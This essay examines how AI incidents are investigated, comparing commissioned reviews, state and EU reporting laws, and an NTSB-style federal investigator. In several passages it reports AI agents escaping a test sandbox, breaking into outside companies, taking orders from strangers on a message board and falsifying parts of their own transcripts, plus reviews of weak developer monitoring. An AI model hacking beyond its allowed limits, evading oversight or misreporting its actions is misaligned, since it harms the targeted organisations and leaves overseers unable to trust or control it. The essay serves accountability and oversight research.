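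Having a colleague review the work may not remove such a bias. Bloomberg BNA's *Study Suggests Audit Reviews Can Absorb Biases of Auditors* (2015) describes an experiment in which 119 managers at two Big Four firms reviewed an auditor's work on a client. Their recommendations depended on whether they had read that the auditor found the client's financial controller, whom they had never met, "extremely pleasant" or arrogant and condescending. The researchers did not change anyone's pay.

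### How little is known about law firms

No one seems to have run a similar experiment on law firms, systematically compared their findings with what regulators later established, or compared the findings of firms with and without earlier ties to the client. General Motors, Toshiba and similar cases allow individual comparisons, but people study them because they became notorious, so they may not be typical.

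The closest evidence comes from Rebecca Files and Michelle Liu's study of 526 companies that announced major corrections to their accounts between 1997 and 2017, summarised in their CLS Blue Sky Blog post *The Importance of Independent Internal Investigations* (2022). Independent directors led the investigation at 52% of the companies, and managers, in-house lawyers or others without that independence led it at the rest. Chief executives were almost 50% more likely to leave after an investigation led by independent directors, and the SEC was 36% less likely to punish the company. Hiring an outside law firm made no measurable difference to the risk of SEC punishment.

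These figures fit the view that who oversees the lawyers matters more than whether lawyers are involved. But Files and Liu measured the consequences of investigations rather than their accuracy. A chief executive may leave because investigators found the truth or because the board needed someone to blame. Companies that put independent directors in charge also differed in other ways. For example, they tended to have more serious misconduct and less powerful chief executives.

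Some practitioners argue that earlier work for a company should not disqualify a law firm from investigating it. Bloom, Nall and Malone (2018), in *Rethinking Independence in Internal Investigations*, point out that Justice Department guidance contains no such rule. They suggest that the firm report to someone other than its usual contact and insist on authority to follow the facts. Those steps could protect the lawyers from pressure by a particular manager, but they would not remove the firm's wish to keep the client.

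### Does reputation keep investigators honest?

Law firms can reasonably reply to the experiments that they would lose valuable business if regulators stopped believing them. King & Spalding, for instance, advertises in *Independent Investigations* that it has "earned the highest level of credibility with enforcement authorities". A lawyer who hides evidence from prosecutors also risks professional discipline. In 2015 a senior Justice Department official warned that prosecutors would "pressure test" companies' investigations, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. Paul Hastings' *Neither a Whitewash nor a Witch Hunt Be* warns that a company desperate to satisfy the government may also compromise the investigation's independence in the other direction.

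However, a firm can also profit from a reputation for leniency. Auditors in Gujarat had reason to build one because the plants they audited hired them. King & Spalding promises on the same page to guide clients to "the best possible outcomes". A board may want a report that is both credible and mild. The firm can often provide both unless someone with legal powers is likely to discover what it left out, and after many AI incidents nobody will be in a position to do so.

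Credit rating agencies also depend on their reputation for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

The effect could be larger for law firms than in the experiments, because a law firm owes loyalty to its client, whereas auditors and forensic experts are meant to be impartial. It could also be smaller, because a special committee may sincerely want to hear bad news, while a prosecutor clearly wants a high risk score.

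AI evaluators who take no fee may still depend on future access, as METR acknowledged after the Hugging Face investigation. No experiment has tested whether access influences experts the way money does, but the audit managers' reactions suggest that goodwill can influence a judgement without payment. The risk is probably greatest where the evidence is ambiguous, as it was when METR judged whether agents had meant to deceive.

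### Remedies for deliberate and unconscious bias

An investigator may shade a report deliberately, for example by omitting a finding to keep a client, or may read ambiguous emails charitably and sincerely believe the result. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the second process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals often do not realise how compromised they have become. Gujarat's auditors mostly illustrate deliberate shading, while the forensic experts and accountants seem mainly to have been biased without knowing it.

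Penalties and surprise checks work best against experts who slant their findings deliberately, because they know they are doing it and can stop. They do less for experts who believe their findings are accurate, though a check may still reveal the error to others. Appeals to conscience are weaker still. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that forensic experts recommend "will power" and "introspection" as remedies for bias. But when Murrie's team sent participants their own scores and asked who was most vulnerable to bias, older experts named younger ones and newcomers named veterans.

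Disclosing a conflict may not help much either. Martin summarizes Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore as arguing that readers cannot judge how much to discount a conflicted auditor's opinion, and that disclosure might make the auditor more biased.

More structured methods are meant to reduce unconscious bias, and the smaller effect on the Static-99 suggests that they can. But when Otzipka and Volbert had half of their participants compare rival explanations in a formal grid, the grid made no significant difference to the participants' ratings or choice of evidence.

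Hiding the client's identity is more direct, but a law firm can hardly interview a company's staff without knowing whom it works for. Hiding it might be possible for part of a technical investigation. An analyst could classify a sample of agent transcripts without knowing which developer supplied them or which interpretation it preferred, if the transcripts did not reveal this.

Having someone other than the company choose the investigator reduces both kinds of bias, because the investigator has one less reason to please the company and feels less on its side. But random selection requires enough qualified candidates. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the experiment's first year, whereas few groups can investigate an AI agent. Widening the pool could mean accepting less skilled investigators, and in Italy random appointment helped more where the auditors had more expertise.

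## What governments can require after an incident at an AI developer

A government can choose the investigator and set the questions itself instead of leaving both to the company, but only if it has the legal power to investigate. US states with frontier AI laws mostly rely on developers to report their own incidents. The European Union can also demand documents and examine models. The United States has no agency that investigates AI accidents as the NTSB investigates plane crashes, although several proposals for one appeared in 2026.

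### California's Senate Bill 53

The first American law of this kind, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
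2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model threatens to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law would not cover a coding agent that deleted a hospital's appointment records unless a patient came to harm.

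A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office of Emergency Services only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report when it learns more, but the law does not require it to look for a root cause.

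The public cannot obtain these reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The office may pass them to the governor, legislators, federal officials and other state agencies. From January 2027 it must also produce a yearly report that combines information from the incidents and leaves out names.

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review what it receives, but gives it no power to demand agent transcripts, question engineers or run a model. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. A large developer can incur that penalty for failing to report, for misleading the public about catastrophic risk or for breaking its own published safety framework. The state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find such violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's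 *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

The first three categories do not cover the attack, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Whether OpenAI had to report it therefore depends on the fourth. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, worked through that category's elements soon after OpenAI's first disclosure and concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report the attack.

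They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts but had rarely tried to deceive humans.

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. It covers deception only during an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of test, but that is broader than the law's wording.

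The hardest element to satisfy is catastrophic risk. The attack involved two of the routes to catastrophe that SB 53 lists, a cyberattack without human oversight and an escape from the developer's control. But the law also requires a link to harm on an enormous scale, and Arnold and Llerena thought a break-in that did limited damage was too remote from such harm. OpenAI probably had no duty to report under SB 53, although the case for a duty was stronger at the end of August than in July.

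California's officials assessed the attack before that evidence was public. On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI and METR published their reports 16 days later. Under the law, developers can also have to assess an incident before they have the evidence, because a company may not know that its model used deception until it has investigated.

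An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, KQED reported. OpenAI later promised them a technical report, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Neither statement establishes that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53, and any such filing would be confidential.

OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would fit the Hugging Face attack much better. But the changes she describes would not give the state any new power to investigate.

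### What attorneys general can obtain

State attorneys general can use older consumer protection laws, which let them issue subpoenas. On August 3, 15 of them wrote to Sam Altman about the Hugging Face attack. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General's Office issued *Subpoena No. 26-0007* (2026), which covers the attack and any other unauthorised access by OpenAI's models in July. The subpoena refers to OpenAI's blog post as it stood on August 6, so the company cannot change the meaning of the demand by editing the post.

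California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and served a subpoena around the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued the company on November 16. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state says OpenAI responded to subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

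OpenAI replied that it had been open, pointing out that it had "commissioned and published a separate independent report", presumably METR's. But Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without proper oversight and ignoring signs that they had escaped. METR had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, so OpenAI cannot use METR's report to rebut those accusations, however accurate the report is.

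The court has not yet tested either side's account. The case may force OpenAI to disclose much more than it gave METR, but a lawsuit is a slow way to find a root cause. Bonta has to prove a public nuisance claim and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, which carry penalties of $2,500 each. OpenAI has strong reason to let its lawyers control what its engineers say. It can also claim privilege over the lawyers' investigation, and the two sides could settle before the public learns much.

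### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk. The act and a newer Illinois law, SB 315, define a critical safety incident exactly as California's SB 53 does, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would raise the same doubts in all three states.

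New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But Berman and Oberfield (2025) write in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company could therefore spend weeks deciding whether its model's behaviour amounted to deception and still report on time. Similarly, General Motors' engineers spent years discussing stalling cars without classing the fault as a safety defect.

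New York requires the developer to supply the same four items as California does, in wording that IRMI reproduces. Those items alone would not give the state transcripts to read or a model to test. New York's main advantage is that its Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers will also help pay for oversight. The department could become a more demanding regulator than California's emergency office, but it has not yet received a report.

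### The European Union's AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

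OpenAI has signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The Code sets a deadline of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. It also calls for a root-cause analysis covering the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed, which is far more than California's short statement.

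The Hugging Face attack fits the Code's cyberattack category better than it fits anything in SB 53. There is a good argument that OpenAI owed the AI Office a report, at least about GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already selling. The argument is weaker for the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because the Act mainly regulates models that a company has placed on the European market. KQED's account of the statement that OpenAI had contacted government authorities did not name the AI Office or any other body.

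The reporting duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from August 2, 2026, twelve days after OpenAI told the public about its part in the attack. The Commission can now require a provider to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the model's API or to its source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

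These powers would have let an investigator run the experiments that METR could not. But the Act's articles on general-purpose models do not expressly let officials interview individual employees, and they do not require the Commission to publish what it finds about an incident. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, so American officials might learn about an American company's incident from European officials.

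### Protection for employees who speak up

When the authorities cannot search a company's records, they depend heavily on its employees for information. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish a "covered employee" for disclosing what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and update their directors on those reports every quarter.

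SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this limit to late amendments. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed a hidden message board might not qualify. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 preserves.

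SB 53 also protects disclosures to only a few recipients. An employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with power to deal with the problem. An outside investigator whom the company has invited in is not on the list. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him over the way he communicated with METR. Even if that was the reason, SB 53 would not clearly have protected those communications.

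New York's final RAISE Act left out whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Alabama asked OpenAI to name everyone there who had raised a safety concern, The Next Web reported. The names would tell investigators whom to question, but the request may alarm employees who want to stay anonymous.

### The NTSB as a model

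In a Guardian opinion article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Arnold and Llerena proposed a federal investigator for AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had examined the Hugging Face attack without OpenAI's consent.

The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena documents and witnesses, inspect and test equipment, and require an airline to preserve wreckage and records. It looks for the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it does not impose fines. It publishes its reports and much of the evidence behind them.

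| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it compel evidence? | No, though the attorney general can use other laws | Yes, from the provider | Yes |
| Can it interview staff? | No such power | No express power | Yes, under subpoena if necessary |
| Can it test the system? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the public get its findings? | Anonymous yearly summaries | No duty to publish | Yes |

The NTSB does not employ specialists in every aircraft and engine, so it relies on the party system. It invites the manufacturer, the airline, unions and others to lend technical staff, who work under an NTSB investigator. They help gather facts and may submit proposed findings, but the NTSB writes the analysis. It bars lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents people claiming damages from taking part.

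An AI investigation would need a similar arrangement, because few people outside OpenAI could have explained how its test environment worked. Nine OpenAI researchers helped METR with this, but the company decided what data they could provide. Under a party system, the same researchers would answer the agency's questions, and the company could not end the inquiry or narrow its scope. Keeping lawyers off the technical team would also depart sharply from the lawyer-led investigations that usually follow data breaches.

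Federal law supports this openness by barring the NTSB's accident report from evidence in a suit for damages. Victims can still read the report and use the underlying facts, and courts generally admit the investigators' factual reports. Victims can't use the agency's conclusions in court, but a manufacturer has less reason to dispute the report's details. This would probably be a good tradeoff for an AI incident, provided the agency released enough evidence for victims to build their own case.

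A serious weakness of the party system is that the companies that lend experts are often the ones that victims will sue. Their staff learn about the evidence early and have a reason to steer investigators away from causes that would cost their employer money. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, described this problem in *Safety in the Skies*, a study that the NTSB commissioned in the late 1990s, and recommended that the NTSB make more use of independent experts from universities and laboratories.

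The conflict would be worse in AI, at least at first. After a plane crash, investigators can examine the wreckage, and the airline, the engine maker and the pilots' union all have reasons to challenge the aircraft manufacturer's account. OpenAI had built the model, run the test and kept nearly all the records. Hugging Face had its own logs, but they didn't show how the model had been trained. An AI investigator would therefore need its own technical staff and the right to copy data before the company chose what to hand over.

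### Which bills would create an investigator?

The board Senator Markey proposed in September 2026 comes closest to the NTSB because it would have subpoena power. The bipartisan proposal from November would also create a body to review incidents.

The other main proposals focus on checking companies' models and safety practices. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Blumenthal says it would require independent audits. The department could also demand a model's code, weights and training data. That access would be very useful after an accident, but the bill is meant to evaluate advanced systems before companies deploy them, and it would not create an accident investigator.

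Under the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, the government would license independent organisations to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the bill partly because Anthropic discovered only after OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes this kind of verification. A good auditor might have noticed that Anthropic's monitoring was too weak to catch the break-ins, but finding out why the models behaved as they did would be a separate task.

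In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have relied on evaluators who did not need a licence, and would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Those provisions concern what a company may release, and would not help explain an accident that had already happened.

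Audits support investigations because an auditor can check in advance that a developer keeps the records an investigator will need. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

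### Objections to a public investigator

Expertise is the most immediate problem. Arnold and Llerena accept that states will often lack it, and they want a federal agency to bring in outside groups such as METR. But these groups work closely with the companies, and people move between the groups, the companies and government. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, lists one contributor who has since joined California's emergency office, another who has joined Anthropic, and an adviser now at OpenAI. An agency could reduce its dependence on the companies by building a well-paid permanent staff, though that would take years.

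Companies also worry about confidentiality. An agency that copied model weights or descriptions of security flaws would become a target for spies, and publishing some details would help criminals. Arnold and Llerena propose protecting certain confidential information by law and limiting each investigation to the incident that triggered it. The limit on scope needs care, because several questions they thought the public needed answered, such as whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, would require an investigator to examine earlier events.

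A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a developer has to report only what its risk assessments reveal, it can report less by doing fewer assessments. Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum requirements for the assessments. They also note that companies that disclose voluntarily attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. OpenAI made a similar point when it complained that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had found.

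Public investigations are slow. The Chemical Safety Board spent two years on the Texas City explosion, and an AI developer could replace a model several times in that period. An investigator could address this delay by publishing early findings, as the board did. But legal powers may matter most in the first few days, when an order to preserve transcripts, logs and the model could save evidence that nobody can recreate.

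Political control is harder to guard against, as the dismissal of the Cyber Safety Review Board showed. Congress could make a new body harder to abolish by creating it in law and giving its members fixed terms. But Congress could still underfund it, and a president could appoint members friendly to the industry or hostile to a particular company.

This risk complicates one of Arnold and Llerena's more practical suggestions, which is to give a single agency priority to avoid duplicate investigations. OpenAI could reasonably welcome that, since it has faced demands from Alabama, California and members of Congress over the same events. But if the agency with priority declined to investigate, or political appointees stopped it, other investigators might be unable to step in. A safer law would let the federal investigator go first for a limited time, and let states use their own subpoenas if the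 federal investigator did not act.

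## Terms that would make a commissioned review trustworthy

Until the United States has a public investigator for AI incidents, outsiders will depend heavily on the terms that developers agree with the investigators they hire. The table applies the five tests to the main investigations in the earlier cases. It includes two for comparison that were not commissioned in the usual sense. Microsoft's own staff investigated the stolen key, and Toshiba's shareholders elected the last team.

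| Investigation | Who chose the investigators? | Scope | Evidence | Publication | Technical skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WilmerHale on Altman's dismissal | Two new OpenAI directors | Terms secret | 30,000 documents, dozens of interviews | Unsigned 400-word summary | No technical adviser named |
| METR on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Seven questions, dates set by OpenAI | 1,300 transcripts, no access to the main model | Full report with redactions | Strong |
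| Vinson & Elkins on Enron | Chairman and general counsel | No second-guessing of the accounting | Eight officers, two auditors, the whistleblower | Private letter | No independent accountants |
| Powers committee on Enron | Enron's board | Partnerships run by employees | 430,000 pages, but key witnesses refused to talk | Full report | Outside accountants |
| Valukas on General Motors | GM | The delayed recall | 230 witnesses, but not the supplier's staff | Full report, no interview notes | Enough to explain the defect |
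| Jones Day on Volkswagen | Volkswagen | Terms secret | 700 interviews | None | Unknown |
| Paul, Weiss on Archegos | Four Credit Suisse directors | The bank's loss | 10 million documents, none from inside Archegos | Full report | Former risk manager |
| Mandiant on Capital One | The bank, then its lawyers | Set in a contract before the breach | Logs and malicious software | Court order, to plaintiffs only | Strong |
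| Baker panel on BP | BP, at a regulator's urging | Safety management at five refineries | Site visits, hundreds of interviews | Full report | Strong |
| Microsoft on its stolen key | Microsoft | Set by Microsoft | Key logs missing | Blog post, corrected after six months | Strong |
| Toshiba's 2015 committee | Toshiba | Four areas of accounting | 200 interviews | Full report | Accountants |
| Nishimura & Asahi on Toshiba | Audit committee | One shareholder's vote | Three executives' email | Withheld for four months | Adequate |
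| Elected investigators on Toshiba | Shareholders | The whole meeting, and could widen | Seven people's email | Full report on completion | Adequate |

Most of these investigators had enough documents. Their reviews more often fell short because the company had set a narrow scope or kept the results private, and better engagement terms could have prevented both. Those terms would require an AI developer to spend money and time and give up some control, so each needs to bring enough benefit to justify that.

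### Who appoints the investigator

Managers should not choose their own investigators, as Enron's chairman and general counsel did. A special committee of outside directors is better, but the directors who hired WilmerHale had their own reasons to hope for a mild result. A developer could go further by publishing a list of qualified groups in advance and letting an outsider, such as a retired judge, pick one after an incident.

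This would take preparation, and the judge might pick a group that knows little about the developer's systems. Directors could object that they are responsible for the company's secrets and should not have to hand them to strangers. But the directors would have approved every group on the list, and they could still reject the judge's choice if they published a specific conflict of interest.

Developers are starting to work more closely with outside evaluators, but they still choose the evaluators themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI developer give an embedded team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared these teams to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work on those terms.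 The company said evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the developer or depend on it financially.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally could not audit someone they had lived with or dated. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end its access at any time.

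The social ties are a reason for individual investigators to step aside, but they have not stopped METR from publishing harsh criticism of Anthropic. The developer's power to end access is harder to excuse. A bank cannot remove its supervisors because it dislikes their findings. An engagement agreement can provide some of that protection by fixing the length of the investigation and letting the developer end it early only for a listed breach, with a public explanation.

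### Pay and future work

An investigator who hopes for more work has a reason to go easy on the developer, and the experiments on auditors and forensic experts suggest that even sincere professionals tend to favor whoever hired them. The developer should therefore pay by the hour up to a published limit, whatever the findings. It should also agree not to give the investigator other paid work for a set period, perhaps two years.

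Some good firms would refuse these terms. Developers could fairly add that few people have the right skills, and that a two-year ban would soon exhaust the supply. The ban could instead apply only to the people who lead the investigation and write the report, with specialists who have other contracts advising them on particular questions.

A ban on paid work would not affect METR, which takes no fee but depends on access. An embedded evaluator could also end up investigating its own judgement, for example if it approved a developer's monitoring in March and the monitoring failed in June. In that case, it could tell a new team everything it knew about the systems, but it should not write the report.

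### A scope that can grow

The investigators should start with agreed questions and be free to follow the evidence to earlier events, similar incidents and decisions by managers. In the Hugging Face investigation, an OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might have explained why they took orders from strangers on a message board. METR could only record the remark, because the causes of the behaviour in training were out of scope. It was also not allowed to assess whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

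A wider scope makes an investigation longer and more expensive. Toshiba's board refused a third-party committee partly because it thought the inquiry would have no clear limits, and an AI developer could reasonably raise the same objection. A budget and an end date would set limits without deciding in advance where the cause lies. The investigators would have to give written reasons for each extension, and if the money ran out, they would list the leads they had not followed.

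### Keeping the evidence

Some evidence about AI agents disappears quickly. METR found that most of its transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the software environments the agents ran in had been reset. The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not recover the timestamps with the time and computing power available.

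On the day it discovers a serious incident, the developer should preserve the transcripts, system logs, monitoring alerts, test environments, model weights and training records. It should keep more than seems relevant at first, because its first idea of what is relevant may be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), for example, describes how the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests after the Hugging Face attack and in July reported three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems.

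Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling records to share with METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other incidents as serious. If Anthropic had kept only the records from its first search, nobody could have found the fourth break-in.

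Storing so much data is expensive, and the developer might object that keeping customers' conversations invades their privacy and that keeping a model that has already attacked someone is dangerous. Both concerns justify strict controls. The developer can encrypt the model, as OpenAI did with the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and give an outsider part of the key so that neither side can open or destroy the copy alone. It can also restrict access to customers' data and delete that data once the investigation and any lawsuits are over.

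Investigators may not receive all the records a lab preserves, so they should have the right to draw random samples and check for gaps, as METR did with the message board.

### Running the models

Investigators need to rerun the model under different conditions to test why an agent acted as it did. METR also suggested in its July 2026 proposal removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes, The Decoder reported. That could bring investigators closest to a root cause, but it requires retraining. For the largest models, they would probably have to use smaller versions or repeat only the last stages of training.

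A developer has good reason to be nervous about letting outsiders run a model that has just broken into another company. Its staff could instead operate the model in a sealed environment while the investigators choose the tests and watch the results, so the weights would stay on its premises. The investigators might still need some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's filters against hacking at first hindered METR's analysis, and OpenAI had to give METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them.

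Someone else should also be able to repeat the tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made this point about Anthropic's arrangement with METR, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### Protecting the people who talk

Employees will say little to investigators if they think they could lose their jobs for it, and the dispute over Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI has given AI researchers a reason to worry. Before interviews begin, the developer should tell staff in writing what they may share, with whom and how. No manager or company lawyer should sit in on the interviews. If the developer later wants to punish a witness over their dealings with the investigators, someone outside management should review the decision first.

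These rules would make it slower to discipline an employee who really had leaked secrets. The developer could also argue that staff might use the investigation as cover for taking confidential files. The protection should therefore apply only to what staff send to named investigators through an agreed channel, not to leaks to a newspaper or a competitor.

The terms should also protect people the report criticises. Before the report is published, the investigators should show them the relevant passages, or at least the evidence against them, and include their replies. This causes a short delay, but without it they could end up like the Fuji Television presenter, who disputed a finding but could not see the evidence behind it.

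### Publishing on a fixed date

The investigators should publish the report themselves on a date agreed at the start. The developer then commits to publication before it knows the findings, so it cannot withhold only the bad ones. Without such a date, Volkswagen never published its lawyers' findings, and Toshiba delayed publication for four months.

Anthropic has changed its terms in this direction. It had the right to veto a review that METR published on October 20, 2026. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without the company's approval under the newer arrangement, though EconoTimes noted that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

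A fixed publication date might fall in the middle of a criminal investigation or before engineers have repaired a flaw that other attackers could use. The agreement could allow one delay of up to sixty days for either reason, provided the investigators announce it. The developer also has reason to fear that people will use the report to sue it, but that does not justify secrecy, because the people harmed by an incident have a fair claim to know what happened.

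The developer should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, but readers should be able to see what changed. In May, METR (2026) published both an original and an updated version of a review of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on the differences. That is better than what METR did in the Hugging Face report, where it acknowledged changes to emphasis and tone without showing them.

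### Redactions, and whether they matter

Developers have legitimate secrets, including unrepaired security flaws, personal details and some training methods. OpenAI had the right to remove "any non-public information", which covers nearly everything an investigator learns, so the agreement should list the permitted reasons for a redaction. It should also let the investigators say what kind of material was removed and whether it affects their conclusions.

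The redaction statement in the Hugging Face report followed the wording of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Readers learn more if investigators can also say which way the withheld evidence pointed.

METR's October review examined the section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic made eight claims to show that the risk of catastrophe was low. The first was that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and others were that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

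Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had limited access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

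The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that these examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not see the examples, but they learned from the review that the public version was too reassuring on this point. To its credit, Anthropic redacted nothing from the review and did not use its veto.

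The next reviews showed that a reviewer given deeper access may be unable to publish much of what it sees. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

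In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold meant to give early warning. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts might have read it differently, but the redactions kept them from checking.

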